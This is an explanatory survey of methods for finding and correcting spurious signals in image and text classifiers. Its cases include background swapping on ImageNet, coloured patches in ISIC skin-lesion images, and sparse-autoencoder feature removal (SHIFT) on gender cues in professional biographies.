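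This bias also affects explanations that depend on removing patches. Changing the fill colour changed which patches LIME chose as important for ResNet-50 almost as much as choosing them at random would. Blacking out the patches that LIME ranked highest also changed the prediction no faster than blacking out random ones, so removal is an unreliable way to score explanations of such a network.

Jain and colleagues found two remedies. One is to train the network on images with half of the patches blacked out, so that black patches are no longer unusual inputs. The other is to use a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and turns each into a unit called a token. A convolutional network needs a complete grid of pixels, but a transformer can process any number of tokens, so the investigator can leave out a region's tokens without replacing them. The transformer usually kept its original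 prediction even when large parts of the image were missing, and when its prediction changed, the new one was usually related to the original.

A cheaper correction appeared in 2026. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, give the example of a network that correctly detected a tumour in a brain scan but answered "healthy" after irrelevant parts of the scan were blacked out. They measure the bias by comparing how often the network predicts each class on complete and on masked images. If $p_k$ and $q_k$ are the shares of complete and masked images that it assigns to class $k$, the bias is

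$$
\sum_k q_k \log \frac{q_k}{p_k}
$$

which is zero when the shares are equal. The correction leaves the network unchanged and adjusts only its vector of class scores $z$:

$$
R(z) = Wz + b
$$

The researchers choose the matrix $W$ and the vector $b$ so that the corrected prediction for a masked image matches the network's prediction for the complete image. They fit a separate correction for each fraction of the image removed, which takes a few seconds. On medical images, text and tables, these corrections often reduced the bias more than retraining the whole network did. A single correction for all fractions usually did worse than retraining.

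Sridhar and colleagues conclude that missingness bias is often a superficial problem in the model's outputs. Their measure supports this only in part, because it compares class totals. A network that wrongly changed ten tumours to "healthy" and ten healthy scans to "tumour" would show no bias. The correction could also hide the spurious signals a test is meant to detect. If someone fitted it to photographs with the people removed, it would learn to restore the answer "racket" whenever the person was missing, which would conceal the model's reliance on the person. Fitting it to photographs with random patches missing would reduce this risk.

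Other researchers try to fill the hole convincingly. *What Do They See?* (2026), which studies models for self-driving cars, uses an image generator to replace objects with realistic surroundings, so that a change in the model's output is more likely to be due to the object's absence. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) fills holes in COCO photographs in a similar way, but only for objects that cover 1.5 to 20 per cent of the image and barely overlap with others. This restriction avoids difficult edits but leaves out crowded scenes.

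Realistically filling a hole in an image can introduce a new cue. An image generator might fill a hole in a flower with an insect, because insects often sit on flowers. For this reason, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (*Noise or Signal*, 2020) avoided learned filling when they separated objects from their backgrounds.

### Swapping backgrounds

Xiao and colleagues grouped ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and vehicle. They replaced each object with tiled copies of a strip of background from the same photograph, then trained networks on the resulting images. These networks identified the class of the missing object 40 to 50 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for guessing.

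To find out whether networks trained on ordinary photographs use the background, they cut out each object and pasted it onto a background from another photograph. In one version the new background came from the same class, so a dog stayed in a place where dogs appear. In the other it came from a random class. The difference in accuracy between the two versions, which they call the background gap, measures how much the network depends on a suitable background. The table compares two networks of the same design, ResNet-50:

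| Test photographs | Trained on all of ImageNet | Trained on the nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Background from the same class | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Background from a random class | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Background gap | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |

Random backgrounds lowered the accuracy of both networks by about 20 points, so without the same-class version the two would look equally dependent on backgrounds. But the network trained on all of ImageNet lost 13.9 of those points even when the new background came from the object's own class. Most of its loss therefore came from the rough edges of the pasted object or from the loss of its original scene, not from a background of the wrong class. A similar control for the tennis rackets would replace the player with another person and measure how often the answer changed.

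A black rectangle left in place of an object can still reveal what the object was. A network trained only on objects against black backgrounds correctly classified 23 per cent of pictures from which the object had been removed. Xiao and colleagues suggest that it could use the size of the removed region, which gives some indication of whether the object was a fish or a vehicle.

They also searched for the worst background for each object. For 87.5 per cent of the objects, at least one background in the collection made the network predict the background's class. This figure shows what a determined adversary could do, not how often the network fails in ordinary use. The network classified about 35 per cent of test photographs correctly in their original form but incorrectly when the object was on a random background. That figure probably overstates how many photographs needed their original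 background, since a random background can also mislead the network.

Training a network on objects with random backgrounds made it 17.3 points more accurate on pictures of that kind, but less accurate on the original pictures. More accurate existing networks were better at classifying pictures from the background alone, but they were also more accurate when the background was misleading. A network can therefore use the background when it helps and still recognise the object without it.

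Swapping whole backgrounds is useful when nobody knows which part of the scene matters, but it cannot identify that part. If a network relies on the player to recognize a tennis racket, the background gap would show that something around the racket matters, but not whether it is the player, the net, or the court.

Removing the whole background can also change how a network represents the object itself. Meivar and Avidan (2026), in *Object-Only Is Not Context-Free*, tested ten networks that search for pictures of similar objects. They greyed out everything except the object and kept only each network's internal features for the object's own region. The networks retained between 28 and 67 per cent of their accuracy. When a search failed, the features resembled those of objects on plain backgrounds, so the grey filling had affected even the features that were supposed to describe only the object.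 Accuracy fell to 20 per cent of its original level on average for small objects, and to 80 per cent for large ones.

### Removing one patch at a time

Kang uses token removal to measure how much a vision transformer depends on the surroundings of an object. The transformer divides a photograph into 196 patches. The method leaves out one patch $k$ at a time and records the resulting drop in the model's confidence in the correct class, $\Delta_k$. It then compares the patches inside a box drawn around the object with those outside. The average token spuriosity index (A-TSI) divides the mean influence outside the box by the mean influence inside. The maximum index (M-TSI) uses the single most influential patch on each side:

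$$
\text{M-TSI} = \frac{\max_{k \in \text{outside}} \Delta_k}{\max_{k \in \text{inside}} \Delta_k}
$$

A value above 1 means the most influential patch lies outside the box. For example, if leaving out a patch with a watermark lowers the confidence by 0.3 and leaving out any patch of the object lowers it by at most 0.1, the index is 3.

Kang applied this to three transformers of the same design. One was trained only on labelled images. The other two were first trained on unlabelled images, DINO to produce consistent descriptions of different views of a picture and MAE to reconstruct missing patches. On 26,317 ImageNet photographs that all three classified correctly, the average M-TSI was 0.35 for DINO, 0.64 for the model trained only on labelled images and 0.68 for MAE. DINO also had the lowest A-TSI, at 0.33, compared with 0.54 and 0.61 for the other two.

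High scores often came from watermarks and, in several sports classes, from people. The models relied more on the player than on the ball, much as the COCO network relied on people to identify rackets. For ping-pong balls, the average M-TSI was between 3.2 and 4.8, depending on the model. But the index measures reliance on anything outside the box, whether or not it is spurious. A keyboard's space bar also scored high, although the surrounding keys are good evidence that a bar is a space bar.

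The scores for small objects are also hard to interpret. If an object covers 20 patches, M-TSI compares the largest of 176 values outside the box with the largest of 20 inside. The larger group is more likely to contain an extreme value by chance, so some of the increase for small objects may be an artefact of the formula.

Kang reports that photographs that at least one model misclassified generally have higher scores. Average M-TSI was higher on these photographs for all three models, but A-TSI was lower for two of them, falling from 0.54 to 0.51 for the model trained on labels and from 0.61 to 0.49 for MAE. The evidence that errors go together with reliance on the surroundings therefore depends on the index.

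Nobody has validated the indices on models whose spurious signals are known. As a partial check, Kang compared them with the effect of adding noise to the object or to its surroundings. For 60 to 80 per cent of photographs, depending on the model and the index, the two methods agreed on whether the object or its surroundings mattered more. Scores based on Grad-CAM had almost no correlation with A-TSI.

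Removing patches one at a time can also miss a large cue. A tennis player may cover 50 patches, and a model that loses one of them can still recognise the player from the other 49, so each patch appears unimportant. With an outline of the player, an investigator could leave out the tokens for all 50 patches at once. This would repeat the SPIRE test on a transformer without covering the player with a grey box.

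## Coloured patches beside skin lesions

Unlike the COCO photographs, which came with outlines of every person and racket, the skin photographs of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) had no outlines of their most notorious artefact, a coloured patch on the skin beside the lesion. In this public collection, the patch appears in about half of the images of benign lesions and in none of the images of malignant ones. A network that classifies a lesion as benign whenever it detects a patch is right about every such image in the collection, but could miss a melanoma in a patient wearing a plaster.

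*Dermoscopic Dark Corner Artifacts Removal* (2023) describes an experiment by Nauta and colleagues, who trained VGG16, a standard convolutional network, on data in which only the benign images contained coloured patches. The network misdiagnosed significantly more of the malignant images when the researchers pasted patches into them.

In *Interpretations are Useful*, Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2020) tried to train a network that ignores the patches. They used 21,654 ISIC images whose diagnosis was certain, 19,372 benign and 2,282 malignant.

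### Finding the patches by colour

The researchers wrote a rule to find the patches so that they did not have to outline thousands by hand. An algorithm called SLIC first divided each photograph into segments of neighbouring, similar pixels. A patch usually formed its own segment because its colour differs from the rest of the image. The researchers then computed each segment's average colour and kept those that differed substantially from what they call typical Caucasian skin. Some patches stand out by hue and others by saturation, so they repeated the filter on different colour properties.

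This rule assumes light skin and might mark healthy areas of darker skin as patches. Lesions also differ in colour from the skin around them, so the threshold must separate patches from both lesions and skin. Rieger and colleagues do not report how often the masks were correct. They noticed that their method worked better on patches whose colour was far from light skin, and suggest that the network recognises such patches more easily. Another possible reason is that the rule finds these patches more reliably.

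### From a mask to a training penalty

A network normally learns by adjusting its weights $\theta$ to minimise a loss $\ell$, which is large when its predictions are wrong. With a mask $m$ that is 1 on the patch and 0 elsewhere, researchers can add a penalty $R$ for using the masked pixels:

$$
\min_\theta \sum_{(x,y)} \Big[\ell\big(f(x), y\big) + \lambda R(x, m)\Big]
$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts relative to correct predictions.

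Right for the Right Reasons, a method that Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez introduced in 2017, penalises the input gradient inside the mask:

$$
R_{\text{gradient}}(x, m) = \sum_i \left(m_i\, \frac{\partial \log p(x)}{\partial x_i}\right)^2
$$

where $p(x)$ is the predicted probability. The penalty is zero if tiny changes to the patch's pixels have no effect on the prediction. Because of saturation, which also affects gradient maps, a network could satisfy the penalty and still rely on the patch.

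Rieger and colleagues proposed contextual decomposition explanation penalisation (CDEP), which instead penalises the patch's share of the output. Contextual decomposition passes two quantities through the network. At the input, $\beta$ contains the patch's pixels, with zeros everywhere else, and $\gamma$ contains the rest of the image. Each layer updates both so that they always add up to its ordinary output. At the end,

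$$
g(x) = \beta(x) + \gamma(x)
$$

where $g(x)$ is the list of class scores before the network converts them to probabilities.

A layer that takes weighted sums can process the two parts separately. The ReLU function requires a convention for dividing its output. The one that Singh, Murdoch and Yu developed for convolutional networks in 2018 is

$$
\beta' = \text{ReLU}(\beta), \qquad \gamma' = \text{ReLU}(\beta + \gamma) - \text{ReLU}(\beta)
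$$

If the patch contributes 3 to a neuron and the rest of the image contributes −2, the neuron's output is 1, which the rule divides into 3 for the patch and −2 for the rest. If the patch instead contributes −2 and the rest contributes 3, the output is again 1, but the rule assigns 0 to the patch and 1 to the rest. Without the patch the output would have been 3, so the decomposition misses the patch's suppressing effect on this neuron. This matters for skin cancer because a patch could lead to the answer "benign" by suppressing neurons that respond to signs of malignancy.

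The target for the patch's share is zero, so the CDEP penalty is the total size of that share over the classes $c$:

$$
R_{\text{CDEP}}(x, m) = \sum_c |\beta_c(x)|
$$

The gradient penalty requires the gradient of a gradient during training, which takes a lot of memory in a large network. CDEP avoids this by calculating $\beta$ during the forward pass, but it has an advantage mainly when most of the layers stay fixed. In a small digit-recognition network with every layer in training, CDEP took 17.1 seconds per pass through the data, compared with 11.2 for the gradient penalty and 4.7 for ordinary training, and it used the most memory of the three. For the skin images, Rieger and colleagues retrained only the final, fully connected layers of a VGG16 network already trained on ordinary photographs.

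### Comparison with leaving out the patched images

The researchers compared CDEP with the gradient penalty, ordinary training, and ordinary training without the patched images. The table gives the AUC (also called the AUROC) and the $F_1$ score for detecting cancer.

| Training | AUC, images without patches | $F_1$, images without patches | AUC, all images | $F_1$, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
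| Ordinary | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Ordinary, patched images left out | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| CDEP | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.60 |

The gradient penalty may have performed poorly partly because of the set-up. Because of memory limits, the researchers trained on 16 images at a time with a very low learning rate and could not try many other settings. On a simpler task, where a grey square in the corner of an image indicated which digit it showed, the gradient penalty raised accuracy from 60.1 to 99.0 per cent and CDEP raised it to 97.2.

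CDEP beats simply leaving out the patched images by 0.01 in AUC and 0.02 in $F_1$. These are averages of three runs, with standard deviations of up to 0.006 and 0.012, so the lead may be real but is small. Leaving out the images is also much easier, because it takes only a yes-or-no label for each image and no mask. It discards about 45 per cent of the data, but these results show at most that CDEP learned a little from the lesions in those images. The case for CDEP would be stronger if some of the patched images were malignant, since cancers are scarce in this dataset and discarding them would do more harm.

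In *Machine Learning from Explanations*, Tao and Shokri (2025) argue more generally that removing a known spurious signal and training on clean data is simpler and more effective than penalising the model for using the signal. One reason they give is that the two terms of the loss can pull the weights in opposite directions. They did not test this on skin images, but the ISIC figures give their view some support.

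Neither version of the AUC directly measures reliance on the patches. If no test image has a patch, a network that treats patches as a sign of a benign lesion cannot use them to rank the images. The higher AUC on all images is not good evidence of reliance, because the network trained without any patched images also reached 0.93. The lesions in the patched photographs may be easier to classify. Pasting patches onto malignant lesions, as Nauta and colleagues did, would have tested CDEP more directly.

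### Whether a cleaner heatmap is evidence

Rieger and colleagues also show that the network trained with CDEP gives the patches less importance in its heatmaps. These maps use Grad-CAM, a different measure from the score that the penalty reduced, so they provide some independent evidence that training did more than lower that score. But because the convolutional layers stayed fixed, the networks trained with and without CDEP detect exactly the same patterns in a photograph, including any found in the patches. Their maps differ only in how much weight the final layers give to each pattern.

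Even a real shift of attention towards the lesion may not improve the diagnosis. *Dermoscopic Dark Corner Artifacts Removal* reports that editing out the dark corners of skin images made networks focus much more on the lesion but left their accuracy about the same.

Tao and Shokri consider saliency maps a poor guide to what a network has learned, and instead test its behaviour on new images. In one experiment, they trained networks on 50 simple drawings of foxes with triangular heads and cats with round ones, then tested them on triangles and circles alone. Accuracy averaged 58.7 per cent with ordinary training, 61.6 with the gradient penalty and 77.2 with their own method. Their method makes the network's internal features for the whole drawing resemble its features for the relevant part of the head. The networks trained with the gradient penalty had therefore learned little about the shape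 of the head.

The heatmaps of the skin images were more useful for revealing a signal that nobody had masked. They showed that the networks with and without CDEP had both learned to use rulers, which a penalty on patches does nothing to prevent. In a rough count, 13 per cent of the malignant images and 5 per cent of the benign ones contained a ruler or something similar, because doctors often want a reference for size when they have diagnosed cancer.

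### Changing the masked pixels during training

In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023), Heo, Piratla and colleagues criticised attribution penalties for controlling the network only at the training images. They illustrated this with points on a plane, where the label should depend only on horizontal position. With a gradient penalty, the boundary between the classes was vertical near each training point, as it should be, but curved between them, so vertical position still affected the predictions for new points. Forcing the whole function to be very smooth straightened the boundary, but in a real network such smoothing can also weaken the response to the lesion.

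Their alternative changes the masked pixels during training and requires the network to give the right answer anyway:

$$
\min_\theta \sum_{(x,y)} \Big[\ell\big(f(x), y\big) + \alpha \max_{|\varepsilon_i| \le \kappa} \ell\big(f(x + \varepsilon \odot m), y\big)\Big]
$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is a change of at most $\kappa$ per pixel, $\odot$ restricts it to the mask, and $\alpha$ sets its weight in training. The maximum stands for the most harmful change, which Heo and colleagues tried to approximate in three ways: adding random noise, searching for a harmful change in seven steps, and calculating bounds on the output for every permitted change at once. The bounds are less suitable for large networks.

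In a simplified model, this kind of training provably limits how far the output can move when an irrelevant feature changes. The limit is proportional to the largest gap between a possible input and the nearest one the network has learned to classify well. Better coverage of the possible changes therefore reduces the effect of the irrelevant feature without making the whole function smoother.

Large masks are a weakness of this approach. Heo and colleagues consider a linear model with $D$ irrelevant features that reveal the answer exactly and one relevant feature with some noise. If training adds random noise to the irrelevant features, the relevant one receives the weight

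$$
w_{\text{relevant}} = \frac{K}{K + D}
$$

where $K$ is larger when the relevant feature is more precise. With $K = 10$, its weight is 0.5 if there are 10 irrelevant features but only 0.01 if there are 990. The model can average over many irrelevant pixels, so the noise in each one hardly matters. A gradient penalty can help in such cases. On digit images in which a decoy filled half the picture, accuracy was 72.5 per cent with the gradient penalty, 67.6 with the search for harmful changes, and 96.9 with both.

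For the ISIC images, the researchers trained a small network from scratch and reported its accuracy in three groups. The last column shows the accuracy in each run's worst group, averaged over three runs.

| Training | Benign, no patch | Benign, patch | Malignant | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.9% | 96.5% | 79.6% | 55.9% |
| Gradient penalty | 67.1% | 99.0% | 63.2% | 60.2% |
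| CDEP | 72.1% | 98.9% | 62.2% | 60.9% |
| Random noise | 62.3% | 97.8% | 71.0% | 55.2% |
| Search for harmful changes | 65.4% | 99.0% | 71.7% | 64.4% |
| Bounds on the output | 68.4% | 98.5% | 67.7% | 64.2% |
| Search and gradient penalty | 69.6% | 98.8% | 70.4% | 67.5% |
| Bounds and gradient penalty | 66.6% | 99.6% | 68.9% | 65.2% |

CDEP and the gradient penalty performed about equally here, which adds to the suspicion that the gradient penalty scored low in the 2020 experiment because of its settings. Combining the search with the gradient penalty gave the best result for the worst group, but training took seven times as long as usual.

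Most of the improvement on benign images without patches was offset by lower accuracy on malignant ones. None of the malignant images has a patch, so averaging the accuracy on the two groups measures how well each network tells the lesions apart without help from a patch. The average is 67.8 per cent for ordinary training, 67.2 for CDEP, 65.2 for the gradient penalty and 70.0 for the best combination. CDEP therefore made the network more likely to answer "benign" without making it better at recognising cancer. This would be expected if the network had stopped treating the absence of a patch as a sign of cancer, so it may well reflect lower reliance on patches. But the network missed 38 per cent of the cancers, up from 20 per cent, and a clinic would need to adjust the network's decision threshold before using it.

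Heo and colleagues also tested whether the networks relied on the patches by covering them in benign images with a plain colour similar to skin. Accuracy fell from 99.0 to 62.2 per cent for the network trained with the search, and from 98.5 to 81.6 per cent for the one trained with bounds. Adding the gradient penalty to the bounds gave a similar drop, from 99.6 to 82.5 per cent. The results varied widely between runs, and the covering may have caused some of the errors, but these networks probably still relied on the patches. The test did not include ordinary training, CDEP or the combination with the best worst-group accuracy.

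### Artefacts as directions inside the network

Penalties and pixel changes both require a mask, and a colour rule cannot find a transparent ruler or a pacemaker. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) use the network itself to find such objects. They extend Reveal2Revise, a procedure that finds an artefact the network relies on, represents it inside the network, corrects the network and tests it again.

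The researchers start with a few images that contain the artefact and fit a concept vector $h$ to the activations $a(x)$ of one layer, as TCAV does for hospital tags. They then score all the other images by how far their activations point in that direction:

$$
s(x) = \sum_j h_j\, a_j(x)
$$

People check the images with the highest scores, correct the labels and fit the vector again. The scores separated images with and without band-aids almost perfectly in both VGG16 and ResNet-50. The choice of layer mattered more for pacemakers in chest X-rays, where the AUROC was 0.70 in an early layer of VGG16 and 0.98 in a later one. The procedure also found rulers and pacemakers that were missing from the existing labels.

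The score is a sum in which neuron $j$ contributes $h_j a_j(x)$. To locate the artefact, the researchers pass these contributions back to the pixels with layer-wise relevance propagation, which produces a heatmap of the artefact. A brightness threshold turns the heatmap into a mask, which can then be used in a gradient penalty.

Such a mask shows the pixels that make the network detect the artefact, which may cover only part of it. When the researchers added a black surround to skin images, like the edge of the view through a microscope, the heatmaps highlighted only the border of the circle, so the resulting masks overlapped poorly with the whole black area. This may not matter much for training, provided that the network doesn't start using the unmasked part instead.

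### Artefacts without an outline

Band-aids and rulers are localised artefacts, which occupy one part of the image. Pahde and colleagues distinguish them from non-localised ones, such as a slight change in colour or brightness from a different scanner. A mask for a brightness change would cover the whole image, so penalising the network for using the masked area would train it to ignore everything. Finding a direction inside the network that represents an artefact requires only a label for whether each image has it, so this approach works for both kinds.

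The researchers use the direction to correct the network in two ways. One is to retrain it with a penalty on the gradient along $h$:

$$
R_{\text{direction}}(x) = \big(\nabla_a f(x) \cdot h\big)^2
$$

The other needs no training and subtracts the artefact from the activations each time the network processes an image:

$$
a'(x) = a(x) - \lambda(x)\, h
$$

where $\lambda(x)$ can be set so that the activation along $h$ equals its average in clean images.

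The vector that best detects an artefact may not be the best one to subtract, because a classifier also adjusts its weights to cancel out unrelated variation. Pahde and colleagues recommend that corrections use a vector based on the covariance between the activations and the artefact labels. With yes-or-no labels, this is the average activation of images with the artefact minus the average of those without it.

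The researchers tested the corrections on artefacts they inserted themselves, so the results do not show how well the methods work on real band-aids. In the skin images, 20 per cent of the melanomas had the black surround. A ResNet-50 trained on these images had an accuracy of 0.87 on clean test images, but only 0.28 when every test image had the surround. Subtracting the direction only when the artefact seemed to be present raised accuracy on images with the surround to 0.60 and left accuracy on clean images at 0.87. The researchers also brightened some chest X-rays of enlarged hearts, and the same correction raised accuracy on brightened X-rays from 0.42 to 0.76. Retraining with the directional penalty worked best for ResNet-50 and brought accuracy on images with the artefact close to that on clean ones.

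Subtracting the direction from every X-ray, whether or not it was brightened, lowered accuracy on clean images to 0.72, compared with 0.81 for the selective version. Pahde and colleagues call such losses collateral damage, since the direction may also carry information needed for the diagnosis. For example, a network may represent the colours of a melanoma much like natural variation in skin tone.

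Overlap is also a problem in the image. If a ruler crosses a lesion, hiding the ruler also hides part of the lesion, and penalising the ruler's pixels discourages the network from using the lesion there. Rieger and colleagues tested an extreme case. They gave each digit from 0 to 9 its own colour in training and inverted the colours for testing. Colour and shape occupied the same pixels, so no mask could separate them. Test accuracy was 0.2 per cent with both ordinary training and the gradient penalty. CDEP reached 31.0 per cent, compared with the 10 per cent expected from guessing, by penalising the contribution of single pixels, which carry colour but no shape.

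### Deleting neurons or retraining

Another way to correct a network is to delete the neurons that respond to the artefact. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a VGG16 network that detects melanoma. The method, SemanticLens, collects the image regions that activate each neuron most strongly and passes them to a second model that can compare images with written descriptions. An investigator can then search for neurons that match a phrase such as "band-aid".

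The search found neurons for blue band-aids, measurement scales and reddened skin. The band-aid and red-skin neurons contributed strongly to predictions that a lesion was not melanoma. Dreyer and colleagues then compared two corrections. The first deleted 40 of the 512 neurons in the layer before the output. The second removed the images with artefacts from the training data and retrained the network with artificial artefacts added at random to balance the data.

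Both corrections slightly improved accuracy on images without artefacts. To measure reliance on artefacts, the researchers pasted rulers and plasters from real photographs into clean test images, or gave the images a reddish tint. Retraining strongly reduced the effect of these artefacts. Deleting the neurons reduced it only slightly, and the tint still lowered accuracy on lesions other than melanoma by more than 20 per cent.

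The remaining neurons probably also carried information about the artefacts, since networks often spread a feature over many neurons. The effect of the tint suggests this too. The neurons for red skin pushed the output towards "not melanoma", so a red tint should have made the network better at classifying harmless lesions, but it made the network worse. The tint must therefore also have affected the output by another route, which deleting those neurons could not block.

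## Gender in professional biographies

Information about gender in a biography is spread over many words, much as the skin network's information about plasters was probably spread over many neurons. An Alignment Forum post, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, quotes a nurse's biography that contains "she", "her boys", the name Alison and "mother of two". Unlike a planted marker word, which has a definite place, these cues can't all be covered by a single mask.

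Bias in Bios is a dataset of biographies labeled by profession and gender. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) used it to create a worst case in which the training set contains only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicts profession perfectly. The test set has equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

The classifier is a linear model whose input is the internal activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model, averaged over the words of a biography. On the balanced set, it predicted the correct profession 61.9 per cent of the time. If "nurse" is counted as "female" and "professor" as "male", its predictions matched the person's gender 87.4 per cent of the time.

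These two figures, $p$ for profession and $g$ for gender, reveal more when combined. For a male professor or a female nurse, an answer is right about both or wrong about both. For a female professor or a male nurse, it is right about exactly one. The classifier's accuracy on profession is therefore

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{matching biographies} &= p + g - \tfrac{1}{2}\\
\text{conflicting biographies} &= p - g + \tfrac{1}{2}
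\end{aligned}
$$

which gives 99.3 per cent for biographies that match the training pattern and 24.5 per cent for those that conflict with it. When gender and profession pointed to different answers, the classifier followed gender three times out of four. A classifier that ignored gender would score about 50 per cent on it.

### Rewriting a network's activity as features

Single neurons are hard to interpret because most of them respond to many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites the activity at one point in a model as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. If $x$ is the activity, then

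$$
x = \sum_i f_i(x)\, v_i + b + \varepsilon(x)
$$

where $v_i$ is a fixed direction for feature $i$, $f_i(x)$ is how active that feature is (usually zero), $b$ is a constant, and $\varepsilon(x)$ is whatever the features fail to reproduce. Training minimises

$$
\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i(x)|
$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction without the error term. The first part rewards accuracy and the second rewards using few features.

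Marks and colleagues trained such autoencoders on general text for many points in Pythia-70M, with 64 times as many features as there are numbers in $x$. The error term still accounted for between 1 and 15 per cent of the variation. Each $v_i$ is a direction inside the network, like the artefact directions in image models, but nobody chooses its meaning in advance, so someone has to work out afterwards what the feature responds to.

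### Switching off the gender features

Marks and colleagues' method, SHIFT (sparse human-interpretable feature trimming), starts by finding the features that most affect the classifier. A feature's effect is the change in the classifier's loss when the feature is set to zero. There are far too many features to set to zero one at a time, so the researchers estimated the effects with a version of integrated gradients. They identified 67 features this way.

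Next, they judged whether each feature was relevant to profession by checking which passages of general text activated it most and which words' probabilities changed most when it was disabled. One feature responded to female-related words in biographies of women and made words such as "husband" and "née" more likely, so they marked it for removal. They kept another that responded to "RN" and "nurse". They judged 55 of the 67 features irrelevant, many of which detected gendered pronouns or names.

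They then set those 55 features to zero whenever the model ran. As an optional last step, they retrained the linear classifier on the same biographies of male professors and female nurses. The table gives the results on the balanced set, with the two middle columns calculated from the formulas above.

| Method | Profession | Gender | Matching | Conflicting | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
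| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 99.3% | 24.5% | 24.4% |
| Concept keywords | 83.3% | 60.1% | 93.4% | 73.2% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 92.5% | 84.5% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 95.1% | 91.1% | 89.0% |
| Neuron skyline | 75.5% | 73.2% | 98.7% | 52.3% | 41.5% |
| Feature skyline | 88.5% | 54.3% | 92.8% | 84.2% | 62.9% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 92.4% | 93.6% | 91.9% |

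The keyword method gives a classifier only each biography's similarity to 20 words such as "hospital" and "tenure". The skylines use the balanced data to choose what to remove, which SHIFT does not. For the feature skyline, the researchers removed the 55 features with the largest effect on gender accuracy, and the result was almost the same as with human judgement. The feature skyline's worst-group figure looks like a mistake, because if the two conflicting groups average 84.2 per cent and one scores 62.9, the other would have to score above 100.

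Marks and colleagues abandoned a version of SHIFT that used neurons because they could interpret almost none of them. Machine-learning researchers rated the interpretability of the units with the largest effects on this task, giving features an average of 81.5 out of 100 and neurons 36.0. Less specialised raters might have found the features harder to interpret. The neuron skyline, which needed no interpretation, still classified only about half of the conflicting biographies correctly.

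Gender accuracy fell slightly after retraining, although retraining could have undone the repair because gender still predicted every label in the training set. The retrained classifier does 4 percentage points better on matching than on conflicting biographies, so it probably still uses gender a little.

### Deleting the words instead

The Alignment Forum post tried a much simpler fix on the same task, deleting pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies before training the classifier. Using activations from layer 1 of Pythia-70M, the classifier reached 93.7 per cent accuracy overall on the balanced set and 89.2 per cent in the worst group, about the same as SHIFT with retraining. The classifier evidently didn't rely much on the first names and words such as "mother" that remained in the text.

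Deleting the words gave only 86.5 per cent with activity from layer 4, which Marks and colleagues had used. Later layers may combine the remaining clues into a stronger signal of gender. An investigator who had only biographies of male professors and female nurses could not have known that layer 1 was the better choice.

SHIFT also depended heavily on individual words. Ten of its 55 features came from the model's first step, which gives each word a vector regardless of the words around it. According to *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, switching off only those ten gave an accuracy of 85.6 per cent overall and 72.3 per cent in the worst group. Switching off only the other 45 gave 84 and 58.5 per cent. Switching off either set achieves most of the improvement, which suggests that both remove much of the same information, at different stages of the model.

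The post concludes that the task is too easy to show that SHIFT is useful, which is a fair criticism. But the post doesn't show that deleting words would work as well on other tasks. Someone has to know that gender is the problem before they can list gendered words, whereas SHIFT only requires a person to judge which features are unrelated to the job. If the professors had all come from one university, a person reading the features might have noticed that too.

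### Turning SHIFT into a score

Reading features by hand is too slow for comparing hundreds of autoencoders. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, therefore automated the procedure and used it to grade the autoencoders themselves. Their spurious correlation removal score is

$$
S = \frac{a_{\text{removed}} - a_{\text{biased}}}{a_{\text{ideal}} - a_{\text{biased}}}
$$

Here $a_{\text{biased}}$ is the accuracy of the biased classifier, $a_{\text{removed}}$ its accuracy after the chosen features have been set to zero, and $a_{\text{ideal}}$ the accuracy of a classifier that learned the intended label directly. For SHIFT without retraining, the figures in the table give

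$$
S = \frac{88.5 - 61.9}{93.0 - 61.9} = \frac{26.6}{31.1} \approx 0.86
$$

so removing the features closed 86 per cent of the gap. The neuron skyline would score 0.44. A score below zero would mean that the removal did more harm than good.

The automated version chooses features with a second linear classifier, trained to predict gender. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, rank each feature by

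$$
I_i = (v_i \cdot w)\,\big(\bar{f}_i^{\text{ women}} - \bar{f}_i^{\text{ men}}\big)
$$

where $w$ is the gender classifier's weights and $\bar{f}_i$ is the feature's average activity in each group. A feature ranks high if it is more active for one gender and also moves the gender classifier's output.

This version assumes more knowledge than the human one. In a set of male professors and female nurses, a classifier trained on gender would be identical to one trained on profession. To separate the two, the investigator needs biographies in which gender and profession vary independently, and anyone who has those could skip the autoencoder and train the classifier on balanced data. The score is therefore useful for testing autoencoders, but not as a practical way to fix a classifier.

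The 2024 paper also tried a version closer to the original, in which a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judged what each feature was about. Its judgments agreed moderately with human labels (Cohen's kappa was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Scores with and without this judge correlated at 0.81, so leaving it out changes the comparison between autoencoders only somewhat.

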